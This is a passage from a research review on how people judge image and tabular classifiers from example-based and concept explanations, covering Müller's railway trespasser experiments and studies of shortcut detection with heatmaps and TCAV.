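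Feature explanations didn't improve people's decisions and led them to accept more wrong answers. With examples, people accepted fewer wrong answers and made better decisions than either they or the AI did alone. They couldn't have done this by copying the neighbours' true labels, which would have given the right answer in only 63% of the income cases and 60% of the biographies. But the AI was easier to beat than usual because the researchers had deliberately included many of its errors. It was right in just 10 of the 16 cases, while its normal accuracy was 81% for incomes and 75% for biographies.

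The recordings suggest two reasons why examples worked in the biography task. First, the examples appeared separately from the text, so people could form their own opinion of the case before looking at them. Coloured highlights covered the text, and one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading more. Second, the examples showed people when the AI had been wrong about a very similar person, which warned them that it could be wrong again. Most of the image experiments instead show neighbours from the predicted class, whose labels agree with the decision by design.

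The result may not apply to images. In a profile, a viewer can see that two people have the same occupation but work different hours. The program also measured similarity on these listed features, so people could follow why two profiles matched. Bird photographs come without such a list, and the network may rate two of them as similar for reasons that nobody can name. The sample was also small, with three wrong AI answers per person for each type of explanation, or 78 in total. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and 42% considered themselves experts.

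In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether AI models standing in for the participants would reproduce this result. They gave 14 models an adapted version of both tasks under three conditions, which were no AI advice, advice with feature weights, and advice with two neighbours. They then compared how the conditions ranked for the models with how they had ranked for people. In the income task, people had been most accurate with neighbours, less accurate without advice and least accurate with feature weights.

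The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. All 14 models had a positive value for incomes, and four matched the human order exactly. Another nine scored 0.5. With three conditions, that means two neighbouring places were swapped, so the score doesn't show whether examples came first. A random order would give a positive value half the time, but rarely for all 14 models if they were independent. The researchers also estimated a 95% range for each model by resampling the answers, and for eight models the whole range was positive.

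In the biography task, the models were already so accurate without advice that explanations could add little, and Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main analysis. They recommend tests with models as a supplement to studies with people. Like the original study, their test used tables and texts, so it doesn't show how similar images affect decisions. It also compared the overall accuracy of the conditions, which could rank in the same order for a model as for people even if the model accepted and rejected different kinds of advice.

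### What better error detection costs

The displays that helped people catch errors included something that could reveal a mismatch, such as a typical member of the class, a rival species, a marked part or a neighbour that the AI had misclassified. FGNS helped people catch errors while barely changing their ratings of right decisions, though only with digits. In the bird experiments, people who rejected more wrong labels also rejected more right ones.

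Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier is right. PCNN raised people's rejection of wrong labels by 27 points and lowered their acceptance of right ones by 11. A display with those effects improves people's overall accuracy only when more than about 29% of the classifier's labels are wrong. The next table gives the highest classifier accuracy at which each display would still help, assuming that people accept right labels and reject wrong ones at the same rates as before.

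| Display on birds | Fewer right labels accepted | More wrong labels rejected | Improves overall accuracy if the classifier is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five species instead of one | 11 points | 27 points | 71% of the time |
| EMD-Corr boxes shown instead of hidden | 8 points | 15 points | 65% of the time |
| CHM-Corr boxes shown instead of hidden | 7 points | 15 points | 69% of the time |

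These classifiers labeled about 83% to 89% of the images in their full test sets correctly. If people saw right and wrong labels in those proportions, PCNN would reduce their overall accuracy from about 83% to 76%, even though it improved their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones. People might become less suspicious once they noticed that most labels were right, but the participants had no chance to learn this.

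Overall accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong label and rejecting a right one, which is often unreasonable. At an accuracy of 88.59%, PCNN is worth using if accepting a wrong label does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If somebody is lying on a railway track and the AI labels the scene "not dangerous", accepting that label is far worse than stopping a train unnecessarily. A birdwatcher with a photo album has less reason to tolerate rejecting so many right labels.

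Designers can also reduce this downside by showing people fewer decisions. *Visual correspondence-based explanations* estimated the accuracy when the system accepts its most confident labels automatically and people judge only the rest. For birds, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.3% with CHM-Corr boxes but fell from 87.4% to 86.7% with plain neighbours. On ImageNet, it rose by about 2.5 points both with CHM-Corr boxes and when people saw no neighbours.

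## Whether people accept images that match only in part

A search through a real dataset rarely returns five photographs that match the classified image in every respect. For a photograph of a person walking on railway tracks, it may return people standing on tracks or people walking somewhere else. Whether such a mismatch counts against the classifier depends on which feature differs and how. Müller tested whether people make these distinctions when they rate an AI.

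### Generalising over a feature and misrepresenting it

Suppose the AI has labelled the person walking on the tracks "dangerous". In one set of concept images, everybody is on the tracks, but some people walk and others stand. Because the action varies, this set suggests that the classifier generalises over it, treating people on the tracks alike whatever they are doing. In another set, all five people stand on the tracks. Because none of them walks like the person in the classified image, this set suggests that the classifier misrepresents the action, representing a walking person as a standing one.

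These sets lead to different expectations about new photographs. A classifier that generalises over actions should also recognise a person kneeling on the rails, while one that confuses walking with standing may be right about this photograph but could be wrong about others where the danger depends on the action.

As with the signal boxes, how well a set of example images supports either reading depends on how common the feature is in the dataset. If nearly all pictures of people on the tracks show someone standing, five examples that show someone standing are not evidence of confusion.

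A precise match can be a warning sign too. If all five people walk on the tracks, like the person in the classified image, the classifier may depend on both walking and the tracks, and miss someone sitting on them. But generalising is harmless only for features that matter little. A classifier that generalises over where people are relative to the tracks ignores the main source of danger.

### Sixty decisions by a simulated AI

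Müller recruited 33 people, with an average age of 29, from the participant pool of a German university. The study used no real AI. Müller put the image sets together by hand from five collections of railway photographs, which made it possible to control what each set had in common with the classified image.

The 60 classified images covered six scenes, with ten similar photographs of each. The scenes were people walking towards the tracks, on them or away from them, people close to the tracks and looking away, and people standing or sitting on a platform. Each scene appeared twice with each of five kinds of image set, once labelled "dangerous" and once "not dangerous". A participant who always judged a scene the same way would therefore have disagreed with the AI about it half the time.

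The table shows the five kinds of set for a person walking on the tracks.

| Kind of set | What the five snippets show | Relation to the tracks | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on the tracks | Same | Same |
| Generalised over action | People on the tracks, some walking and some standing | Same | Varied |
| Consistently wrong action | People standing on the tracks | Same | Different, but the same in all five |
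| Varied relation | People walking on the tracks, next to them, across them or away from them | Varied | Same |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans, or people in dark coats | None shown | Varied |

Each trial began with only the photograph and the AI's decision, and participants pressed a button for "correct" or "incorrect". The next screen added a heatmap on the person and the five snippets, under the heading "Concept: This is what the AI has seen". Participants then answered "How well has the AI done its job?" on a scale from 0 to 100. Finally, they wrote a short label for the snippets and explained their score.

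Participants gave their verdict on the decision before they saw the snippets and could not revise it afterwards. The experiment therefore measures how the images affect people's ratings of the AI, but it can't show whether a poor match would lead anyone to reject a right decision or catch a wrong one. The bird experiment with experts could measure such changes because participants answered both before and after seeing the examples.

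### Generalised sets scored no better than wrong ones

Müller predicted that people would rate generalised sets as high as precise ones, and higher than sets with a wrong action or a varied relation. Müller also expected irrelevant sets to score lowest, and sets with a varied relation to score no better than irrelevant ones. No rating is correct in itself. The predictions describe how people would respond if they wanted a robust classifier and considered the action a minor detail.

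The table gives the average ratings. "Agreed" means that the participant had judged the decision correct, and "disputed" means incorrect.

| Kind of set | Overall | Agreed, "dangerous" | Agreed, "not dangerous" | Disputed, "dangerous" | Disputed, "not dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 62.8 | 90.8 | 86.5 | 40.7 | 33.1 |
| Generalised over action | 54.8 | 78.5 | 76.3 | 38.5 | 25.7 |
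| Consistently wrong action | 56.6 | 81.3 | 74.7 | 37.4 | 33.1 |
| Varied relation | 39.9 | 65.9 | 48.9 | 21.7 | 23.0 |
| Irrelevant | 31.9 | 44.3 | 50.5 | 18.3 | 14.4 |

In the overall ratings, all differences between kinds of set were statistically significant except the one between generalised sets and sets where the action was wrong every time. Generalised sets scored 8 points below precise ones, and sets with a varied relation scored 23 points below precise ones. Sets with a varied relation still scored 8 points above irrelevant ones, although Müller had predicted no difference.

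The lack of a significant difference between the average ratings of 54.8 and 56.6 doesn't prove that people rate the two kinds of set the same. Müller corrected the significance tests for the number of comparisons. Five kinds of set make ten pairs, and the usual form of this correction multiplies each p-value by ten, so a corrected value above 0.9 can come from an uncorrected one of about 0.09. A true difference of a few points is still possible. But the generalised sets had the lower average, so the overall ratings provide no evidence of the advantage Müller expected.

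### How agreement and image match combine

The overall ratings are simple averages of the other four columns, so they don't show how strongly agreement affected the ratings. Across all kinds of set, agreed decisions averaged about 70 points and disputed ones about 29.

Poorly matching images could lower the AI's score almost as much as a disputed decision. The average was 90.8 when participants agreed with "dangerous" and the images were precise. It fell to 44.3 when the images were irrelevant but participants still considered the decision correct, and to 40.7 when the images were precise but participants disputed the decision. A developer therefore can't tell from a score in the low forties alone whether a person thinks that the AI was right for a bad reason, or that it recognised the scene and still drew the wrong conclusion.

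The comparison between 44.3 and 40.7 is rough. Müller reports no direct test of it, and the two averages probably come from different scenes, since most people would agree that a person on the tracks is in danger but dispute that a person on a platform bench is. Each participant also saw each kind of set only six times with each decision, so splitting the ratings by agreement left an average of three per cell. Two participants each had an empty cell, which Müller filled with the average of the others.

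The images made less difference when participants disagreed with the decision. Ratings no longer differed significantly between precise, generalised and wrong-action sets. This makes sense if the AI has labelled a person walking on the tracks "not dangerous", because evidence that it recognised the scene does little to justify that label. Irrelevant images still lowered the ratings further.

Varying the relation in the example images lowered ratings the most when people agreed that a scene was not dangerous. These sets averaged 48.9, about the same as irrelevant ones, compared with 65.9 when people agreed that a scene was dangerous, possibly because the two decisions involve different risks. An AI that treats people on and beside the tracks alike may give unnecessary warnings when it calls a scene dangerous, but it may overlook someone in the path of a train when it calls a scene safe. The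 ratings fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it, and the two averages probably came from different scenes.

### What participants wrote about the images

The short labels give some idea of what people noticed. Müller left out two participants who labelled the classified image instead of the snippets. The table shows how often the other 31 participants' labels contained each kind of information.

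| Kind of set | Relation to the tracks | Action | Surface feature, such as clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 93.8% | 55.6% | 0.3% |
| Generalised over action | 93.8% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Consistently wrong action | 96.4% | 35.1% | 0.6% |
| Varied relation | 87.1% | 37.1% | 0.3% |
| Irrelevant | 12.1% | 30.9% | 41.9% |

People almost always mentioned the relation to the tracks when the snippets showed one, even for sets in which the relation varied and the action stayed the same. Only 37.1% of the labels for these sets named an action. Some of the other labels may have been loose descriptions that fit all five snippets, such as "person near the tracks". But the pattern suggests that people described what they considered important for danger more than what the images had in common. For the irrelevant sets, fewer than half the labels named the shared surface feature, and some participants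 just wrote "person" or "man".

Participants also differed a great deal in how often they named actions, from hardly ever to often, but nearly all of them regularly named relations.

When participants explained their scores, they mentioned the concept images in 87.7% of trials and the AI's decision in 74.4%. The most common reason about the images was the relation to the tracks, at 12.9%. In 7.2% of explanations, people commented on how closely the images matched the photograph, usually to say that they were not precise enough, and nobody complained that they were too precise. Another 4.2% concerned how much the snippets differed from one another, and people mostly wanted less variation. Some lowered their score because the snippets included women or children when the photograph showed a man, or because only some of the snippets showed a platform.

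Participants did not complain about too much precision, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they never saw a clear case of it. Even the precise sets showed different people in different clothes and places, and no set repeated the same person in the same stride.

### Whether people noticed the actions

Müller offers three possible reasons why generalisation brought no benefit. One is that participants didn't notice what the people in the snippets were doing. The labels seem to support this, since most left out the action.

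A person who notices that the actions vary should leave them out of the label, because "person on the tracks" is the best short label for a set in which some people walk and others stand. The sets with a wrong action are more informative, because all five people pictured usually did the same thing and a label could have named it. Only 35.1% of the labels for these sets mentioned an action, compared with 55.6% for precise sets. The people writing the labels may have overlooked the actions. Standing may also have seemed less worth mentioning in a label of a few words, and most of the wrong-action sets showed people standing, while half of the precise sets showed people walking.

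At least some participants must have noticed some of the mismatches, because sets with a wrong action scored 6 points lower than precise sets, and the two were supposed to differ only in the action.

Evidence from outside AI evaluation also suggests that people can find a common theme in varied images. In *Concept Retrieval*, Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025) developed a program that searches a picture's neighbours for a group with a shared theme, such as a dog jumping for a frisbee. They require the images in a group to vary, and note that this can conflict with consistency. In their test with 32 people and 21 sets of images, 95% of participants saw a common concept in the sets before seeing the original picture. When they were then shown that picture, 79% found the concept in it at least partly, compared with 33% for a random picture.

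These participants had no AI decision to judge, and the task told them to look for a common concept. Still, Müller's participants named the relation to the tracks in 93.8% of their labels for generalised sets. They too seem to have found what the snippets shared, but they didn't give the AI a higher score for it.

### Whether people thought the images should be as similar as possible

People may also have assumed that the AI should select images that are as similar as possible, and so seen any variation as a failure of the search. The complaints about imprecise and mixed sets fit this explanation well. In *The Trade-off Between Precision and Robustness in Explainable AI*, a conference abstract on the experiment, Müller concludes that people may expect AI systems "to be maximally precise".

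Researchers often treat similarity among the images in a set as a sign of quality, too. In the FaCT user study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how "interpretable and consistent" each set of images was. A set that varies on purpose is at a disadvantage on such a scale, even if the variation reflects a more robust classifier.

The wording of Müller's experiment may have encouraged the same assumption. A snippet of a standing person next to a photograph of a walking one looks like a plain error under the heading "This is what the AI has seen". A heading such as "The AI treats these scenes as similar" would make it easier to read the difference as generalisation. Müller suggests explaining overfitting and robustness to participants, but that may not be enough. Müller and Klausing warned their participants that overly similar images can be a bad sign, and they still rated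 the AI higher when the action stayed the same (57.4) than when it varied (51.2).

If people value similarity, the tie between generalised and wrong-action sets is easy to explain. The five snippets in a generalised set don't match one another, though some match the photograph. In a wrong-action set, the snippets match one another, but none shows the right action. Participants may have noticed both faults and marked each down by about the same amount. In that case, they could tell generalisation from misrepresentation but saw no merit in generalisation.

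### Whether the precise sets were already general enough

The remaining explanation is that people do value some generalisation, and the precise sets already had the right amount. The images in these sets varied in people's identity, clothing and surroundings. People tend to describe actions at a middle level of detail, such as "walking" rather than "tiptoeing", so five different people walking on the tracks may have seemed as general as the scene required. Precise sets scored 90.8 and 86.5 when people agreed with the decision, which left little room for improvement.

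Some participants disliked even the differences between men, women and children, so the precise sets were probably already too general for them. The experiment can't show whether the other participants prefer some generalisation or want the images to be as similar as possible, because it included no sets more detailed than the precise ones. Müller proposes varying the level of detail in small steps, from five copies of nearly the same movement to any action at all. If ratings rose and then fell along this series, people would have a preferred amount of generalisation, but if they only fell, the wish for maximal similarity would be the better explanation.

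The generalised sets differed from the precise ones in more than the action. For a person standing on a platform, they showed people away from the tracks, some of whom were not on a platform. For a person walking towards the tracks, they included people already on the tracks, which is more dangerous. For a person looking away from the train, some snippets showed people who couldn't see it because something blocked the view. Participants complained about missing platforms, so part of the 8-point loss may not be due to the actions. The published averages combine all six scenes, so they don't show how large this part is.

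### What the ratings leave open

People rated the AI much lower when the relation varied. This looks like the most sensible result of the experiment, because the AI seemed to ignore where a person was. But answers to the question "How well has the AI done its job?" can also reflect people's own sense of danger.

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed this with a simulated AI that only had to find people in short sequences of railway images. The instructions said that it could not assess risks. In one of three experiments, also with 33 participants, the AI sometimes missed people who were hard to see. The average rating was 36.3 when such a person was less than 40 metres away and in the path of the train, and 68.6 when the person was just as close but outside the path. The AI had failed at the same task in both cases, but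 participants rated it by the possible consequences. The 23-point drop in ratings when the relation varied may therefore partly reflect how important people find the distance to the tracks, rather than a conclusion about how the AI represents it.

The label "less relevant" for actions is open to dispute. Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, interviewed 33 train drivers about 15 pictures of possible collisions and coded 11,741 statements. Of these, 6.9% concerned people's location, 5.2% their actions and 7.1% their mental states, such as whether they had noticed the train. For a picture of a person walking between the rails, movement alone made up 13.3% of the statements, because the train would soon hit the person unless they moved away.

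A train driver could have good reasons to prefer a set in which everybody walks, because someone who is walking may leave the tracks in time, while someone who stands still may not have noticed the train. The lower rating for generalised sets may therefore not be a mistake, and the gap might be even larger among drivers. Müller's participants were novices, so their results don't show how experts would rate the same sets. The relative importance of the features could also be reversed in other settings. For example, telling a fight from a hug depends far more on what people are doing than on where they stand.

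Müller also notes that real methods would probably not produce such tidy errors. A real set might contain one person with the wrong action, another on a platform and a third who resembles the first only in jacket colour. Separate sets for position and for actions might make it easier to see which feature the AI generalised over. A caption such as "being on the tracks" might also help, because words can draw attention to what varied images have in common. The experiment tested none of these displays.

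The study also had no set in which the relation to the tracks was consistently wrong. If the AI answers "not dangerous" for a person right beside the rails, and all five snippets show people far from the tracks, this would suggest that the AI represents a close person as a distant one. A mixture of close and distant people would instead suggest that it ignores distance. For actions, people rated sets with a consistent error no lower than sets that varied. It is unknown whether they would be equally indifferent for the relation to the tracks, the feature that matters most.

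## Whether people notice that an irrelevant background repeats

Participants in the experiment on partial matches could reasonably disagree about whether a person's action matters for danger. Müller and Klausing added the background of the scene, which clearly doesn't matter. If the background repeats in all five concept images, the model may have overfitted or learned a shortcut.

### Four features that stay the same or vary

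The 59 participants came from a university's participant pool and were 28 years old on average. Each of them rated 128 decisions by a simulated AI about photographs of trespassers near railway tracks. The concept images could match the classified image in four features:

| Feature | Possible values | Assumed relevance to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | Less or more than one metre | Highest |
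| Direction | Turned towards the tracks or away from them | About as high as distance |
| Action | Walking, or something else such as standing, sitting or kneeling | Lower |
| Background | Scenery at a single railway testing facility | None |

Each feature was either the same, meaning that all five concept images matched the classified image, or varied, meaning that only two or three did. This gives 16 combinations. Participants saw each combination eight times, four with the decision "dangerous" and four with "not dangerous". When the action was the same in all the images, it was always walking.

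Before they started, participants watched a five-and-a-half-minute video that explained concept images using the example of an AI that recognises dogs. They learned that concept images could fit well, be too dissimilar, be too similar or be ill-suited to the decision. The video also stated explicitly that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images.

A viewer who reasons correctly should rate the AI higher when distance and direction stay the same, because this suggests that the AI uses them. The same holds for action, though less clearly. A repeated background should lower the rating. No particular number of points is correct, so only the direction of the difference matters. Participants could have known that the repetition was avoidable, because half of the trials showed varied backgrounds from the same collection. Müller and Klausing nevertheless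 thought it unlikely that people would prefer varied backgrounds. They expected people to prefer sameness in general, and to prefer it more strongly for more relevant features.

### Almost no reaction to the background

| Feature | Average rating when the same | Average rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
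| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 (not significant) |

The preferences for the three relevant features followed the expected order. Those for distance and direction were stronger when participants agreed with the AI's decision. The background made almost no difference, and the slight preference was for the repeated background, which is the wrong direction. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 3.1 points, with positive numbers favoring the repeated background. The data are therefore compatible with at most a very small average penalty for repeating it, even though participants had heard the warning.

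The result also counts against the idea that people simply want concept images to be as similar as possible. If they did, a repeated background should have raised ratings too, and by more than a point or two.

An average difference near zero could come from two groups with opposite preferences, so Müller and Klausing compared each person's average ratings for repeated and varied backgrounds. Most people were more or less indifferent. For 40 participants, the two averages differed by less than 5 points, while 14 preferred the repeated background by at least 5 points and 5 preferred the varied ones by that much.

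The two smaller groups are less certain, because a difference of 5 points can arise by chance. Suppose a person has no preference and their ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The difference between two averages of 64 ratings then has a standard error of about 4.4 points, and it will be at least 5 points in either direction about a quarter of the time. Some of the five people who seemed to reason correctly may therefore be in that group by chance.

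People who preferred the same direction also tended to prefer the same action (a correlation of 0.61). The preference for a repeated background did not correlate significantly with any of the other three. If a general taste for similarity caused all four preferences, they should correlate with each other, although a study of 59 people can easily miss a modest correlation.

### Cases in which a repeated background raised ratings

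The background did seem to matter in some combinations of the other features. The table compares people's ratings of a repeated background and a varied one. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if people had no real preference.

| Distance | Direction | Action | Effect of repeating the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | None (p = 0.696) |
| Varied | Same | Same | Higher ratings (p = 0.043) |
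| Varied | Varied | Same | Higher ratings (p < 0.001) |
| Varied | Varied | Varied | No significant difference |
| The other four combinations | | | No significant difference |

In the first row, a repeated background suggests overfitting, but it neither raised nor lowered people's ratings. Where the distance varies, a repeated background points to a shortcut and should make viewers most suspicious, yet people gave higher ratings in two of these combinations. Müller and Klausing conclude that people seem indifferent to overfitting and even encourage shortcuts.

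The conclusion about shortcuts goes somewhat beyond the data. The clearest sign of a shortcut is a set of images in which distance, direction and action all vary and only the background stays the same. People showed no significant preference for such sets. In the two combinations where they preferred a repeated background, everyone in the images was walking, so the AI would seem to use the action as well as the place. Rewarding the repetition is still a mistake, but people didn't make it in every case where the relevant features failed to match.

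These sets may also have looked coherent because five pictures of people walking through the same scene, at different distances from the tracks, could pass for moments from a single event. With different backgrounds, the pictures would look like a random collection. The experiment can't rule out this explanation.

### How firm these effects are

The analysis combined five two-level factors: the four features and whether the participant agreed with the decision. It therefore contained 31 tests, one for each factor and one for each combination of factors. If no effects exist and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80%. Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2015) warn in *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* that psychologists rarely correct for this.

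The overall preferences for the same distance, direction and action are much too strong to be accidents of this kind. The interactions with the background are more doubtful. Fifteen of the 31 tests concern such interactions, and Müller and Klausing report three with p-values below 0.05:

- background and distance (0.014)
- background, distance and action (0.046)
- background and all three relevant features (0.039)

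If there were no real effects, fifteen independent tests would produce three or more such results only about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that the background mattered somewhere, but it doesn't show which interaction is real. A strong preference in one or two rows of the table could produce all three results, so they don't count as separate discoveries.

One correction that Cramer and colleagues describe requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Even counting only the fifteen interactions with the background, that limit is 0.0033, and the smallest p-value is 0.014, so none of the three passes. Researchers can skip this correction for an effect they predicted, but Müller and Klausing had not predicted that the effect of the background would depend on the other features.

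The comparison with a p-value below 0.001 is stronger evidence, because multiplying the p-value by eight, to allow for the eight combinations of the other features, still leaves it below 0.008. The same adjustment raises 0.043 to 0.34. There is fairly good evidence that participants preferred a repeated background when everyone was walking and both distance and direction varied, but only weak evidence for a broader preference whenever the distance varies. If researchers predicted the first preference in advance, a new experiment could settle whether it is real.

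### Rating the features instead of the AI

To rate the AI lower for a repeated background, a person has to notice the repetition, infer that the AI used the background, and consider this a fault. Participants gave a number but no reasons, so their indifference doesn't show which of these steps failed.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people answered an easier question than the one they were supposed to answer, which psychologists call substitution. It is hard to judge what the AI relied on and whether this will work elsewhere, and much easier to judge whether the matching features matter for danger. Someone who answers the easier question will care a lot about distance, less about action and not at all about the background. The ratings fit this account well, but a person who reasoned correctly would also care most about distance. The evidence for substitution is therefore mainly that people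 did not rate the AI lower when the background repeated.

Müller's person-detection study provides some independent support. The AI in that study only had to find and mark people, so whether a missed person was in danger should not have affected the rating.

Where the people were relative to the train affected ratings more than anything else in the study. In the first of the three experiments, when the AI missed people who were hard to see, its average rating ranged from the 36.3 reported earlier, for people close to the train and in its path, to 81.9 for people far away and outside its path. That gap of about 46 points compares with 42 and 40 points in the other two experiments. A few participants said they had lowered their rating because the AI had marked people who were obviously not in danger, although its task was to mark everyone.

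Part of the gap may have a more sensible cause: a nearby person looks larger, so missing them is a worse failure of detection. But the first experiment also included clearly visible people whom the AI missed. The average rating was about 45 if they were in the train's path and about 65 if they were not, and their distance from the train made no significant difference. The danger itself therefore seems to have lowered ratings.

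Both studies asked how well the AI had done its job, and participants may have taken "job" to mean preventing accidents. If so, they deliberately answered a different question and may have fully understood what the AI was doing. The studies also suggest different kinds of mistake. In the detection study, people considered something outside the AI's task, while in the background study they failed to consider something that affects the AI's reliability.

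Researchers could test the substitution account by asking participants directly which features the AI had used, or whether it would recognise the same danger at another station. If participants named the background and expected the AI to fail elsewhere, they had noticed the problem but left it out of their ratings. If they expected it to work everywhere, they had gone wrong before they rated the AI.

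### Assuming that the AI thinks as people do

People may also fail to blame the AI because they can't imagine it using the background. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people expect an AI to decide as they would, and interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. When people saw saliency maps and predicted an image classifier's answers, their predictions matched the theory. So a person who would never judge danger by the scenery may take a repeated background for a coincidence.

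Such an assumption could matter a lot. In the earlier calculation, five matches on a feature found in half the dataset raised a viewer's suspicion from 10% to 78%. If the viewer had started at 0.1%, the same five images would have raised it to only about 3%.

This account is related to substitution but suggests a different remedy. A clearer question won't help someone who is convinced that the AI ignores the background. They would first have to see it fail because of the background. Explanations may also weaken that assumption. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) found that examples and saliency maps both helped people catch an AI's errors, and that saliency maps helped more.

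### Wanting at least something to match

Neither account explains why a repeated background would ever raise the ratings. Müller and Klausing suggest that when the AI has mixed up distances and directions, people may want it to get at least something right, such as the overall scene.

On this account, the background should matter most when nothing else matches, but people showed no clear preference when distance, direction and action all varied. Perhaps a matching background counts only if the action matches too, or perhaps people had already given up on the AI by then. But adding these conditions would make the account fit almost any pattern of results. A better test would be to repeat another irrelevant feature, such as the colour of a jacket. If people want anything at all to match, this should raise ratings too.

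### Reading the images as a person's examples

The remaining proposal is that people treat the concept images as examples somebody chose to make a point. A teacher who wants to show that distance doesn't affect a decision might show people at different distances in the same place, so that nothing distracts from the difference in distance. A viewer who expects this would take the constant background for good teaching, although in concept images it is a warning sign.

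People infer a lot from what an explainer chooses to mention. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg give the example of Suzy, who has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school and is good at only one. She says she got in because she passed anatomy. Listeners tend to conclude that anatomy was her weak subject, since people usually name the unexpected cause. A program that searches for similar images, however, doesn't choose them for what they would teach the viewer.

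The ratings give this proposal mixed support. Müller and Klausing point out that ratings for same and varied directions differed more when the background was constant, as expected if a constant background draws attention to the direction. For distance, the difference became smaller, because a constant background raised the ratings of sets with varied distances.

Research on reasoning from examples suggests a way to test the proposal. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, told 184 people about three living things that share an invented biological property, and asked how likely it was that a whole group, such as all mammals, has it. Varied examples, such as dogs, rats and whales, were more convincing than similar ones, such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels. The difference was larger when participants believed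 that somebody had deliberately chosen the examples to illustrate the variety of living things with the property than when they believed that a student had opened a book at random pages. Someone who wanted to show that all mammals have the property would be unlikely to choose three small furry ones, so a deliberate choice of similar animals suggests that only animals like them have it.

Researchers could likewise tell half the participants that a person had picked the concept images and the other half that a program had retrieved them. If only the first group preferred a repeated background, this would support the proposal. But believing that a person picked the images could also make participants suspicious of a repeated background, depending on what they think the person was trying to show. If they think the person wanted to show everything the AI counts as dangerous, they may conclude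 from five identical backgrounds that the AI recognises danger only in this place, which is a suspicion they ought to have.

### What the experiment leaves open

Participants didn't penalize repeated backgrounds despite the warning in the video. But the warning was one part of a short introduction about dogs, and participants then spent an hour or more on railway scenes without feedback. Every participant received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it had any effect. Müller and Klausing doubt that better instructions would fully solve the problem. Training with examples of an AI that fails in a new place might still work better than a general warning.

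The design may also have given careful participants a reason to judge the AI leniently. If they assumed one AI made all 128 decisions, they saw the background repeat in half of its explanations and vary in the other half. If the AI depended on the background, its explanations should repeat it more consistently.

Even in the most similar sets, the people differed in identity, clothing and exact posture. Five pictures of the same person might have made participants suspicious, even though five pictures of the same place did not. The experiment also had no sets with a consistent error, such as five example images of people far from the tracks shown with a classified image of someone close to them. Finally, the participants were novices. Train drivers use the surroundings to judge danger, so they might consider the background relevant, although they could learn little from the scenery of a testing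 facility.

The concept images were small, about 12 by 4 centimetres on the screen, but a repeated background was still easier to spot than most real repetitions would be, because the same view, with every object in it, appeared six times, counting the classified image. If the images share only sunny weather, as in the earlier example, viewers have to think of the weather before they can check it. In the earlier experiment on partial matches, Müller found that participants mentioned the weather, the time of day or the general surroundings in only about 1% of their explanations, though that experiment didn't make any of these repeat on purpose. A program could compare how often sunshine appears in the concept images and in the training data, but only if somebody had labelled the photographs by weather.

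## Whether concept explanations help people find shortcuts in real classifiers

Müller and Klausing simulated their railway AI, so nobody could check whether it used the background. With a trained classifier, researchers can add an irrelevant mark to the training pictures of one class, confirm that the classifier depends on it, and then test whether people can tell this from an explanation. Several studies have done this, but some showed people example images while others showed only heatmaps or named concepts with numbers. People's success with one kind of display is weak evidence of how they would do with another.

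### Captions that give away the answer

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. The caption always named the right class for one network, while a random word replaced it in some or all of the pictures for the others. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had been using the picture itself.

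They then showed heatmaps to 50 people recruited online. Each person saw heatmaps from one of two networks, one trained with captions that were always right and the other with random captions, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to that network. Their ratings correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

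Kim and colleagues found by computation that the TCAV scores closely matched what the networks used, but they report no test in which people saw the scores. Yeh and colleagues nevertheless write in a later review that people almost always identified the right cue from TCAV scores. Such a test would be easy to pass, because people could pick the concept with the higher score.

The same problem affects *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which repeated the caption test with a method that shows a heatmap for each named concept and a number for how much that concept contributed. Judges picked the more important concept 98.33% of the time with this method, compared with 71.67% and 65.83% with two ordinary kinds of heatmap. The judges seem to have been AI models, since the paper lists the prompts they received. Neither paper tested example images.

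### Heatmaps that reveal a snowy background

Heatmaps can help people find a shortcut when it lies well away from the object. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 people in total. One classifier was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but used the background, such as snow or grass. Participants first studied pictures together with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for new pictures without heatmaps, so they had to have learned a rule they could apply.

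In the last of three rounds, people who had seen no heatmaps predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly. Those who had learned with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, predicted 84.1%. A control group saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, which were unrelated to the classifier, and scored 61.4%. The improvement therefore came from information about the classifier, not just from seeing a coloured map.

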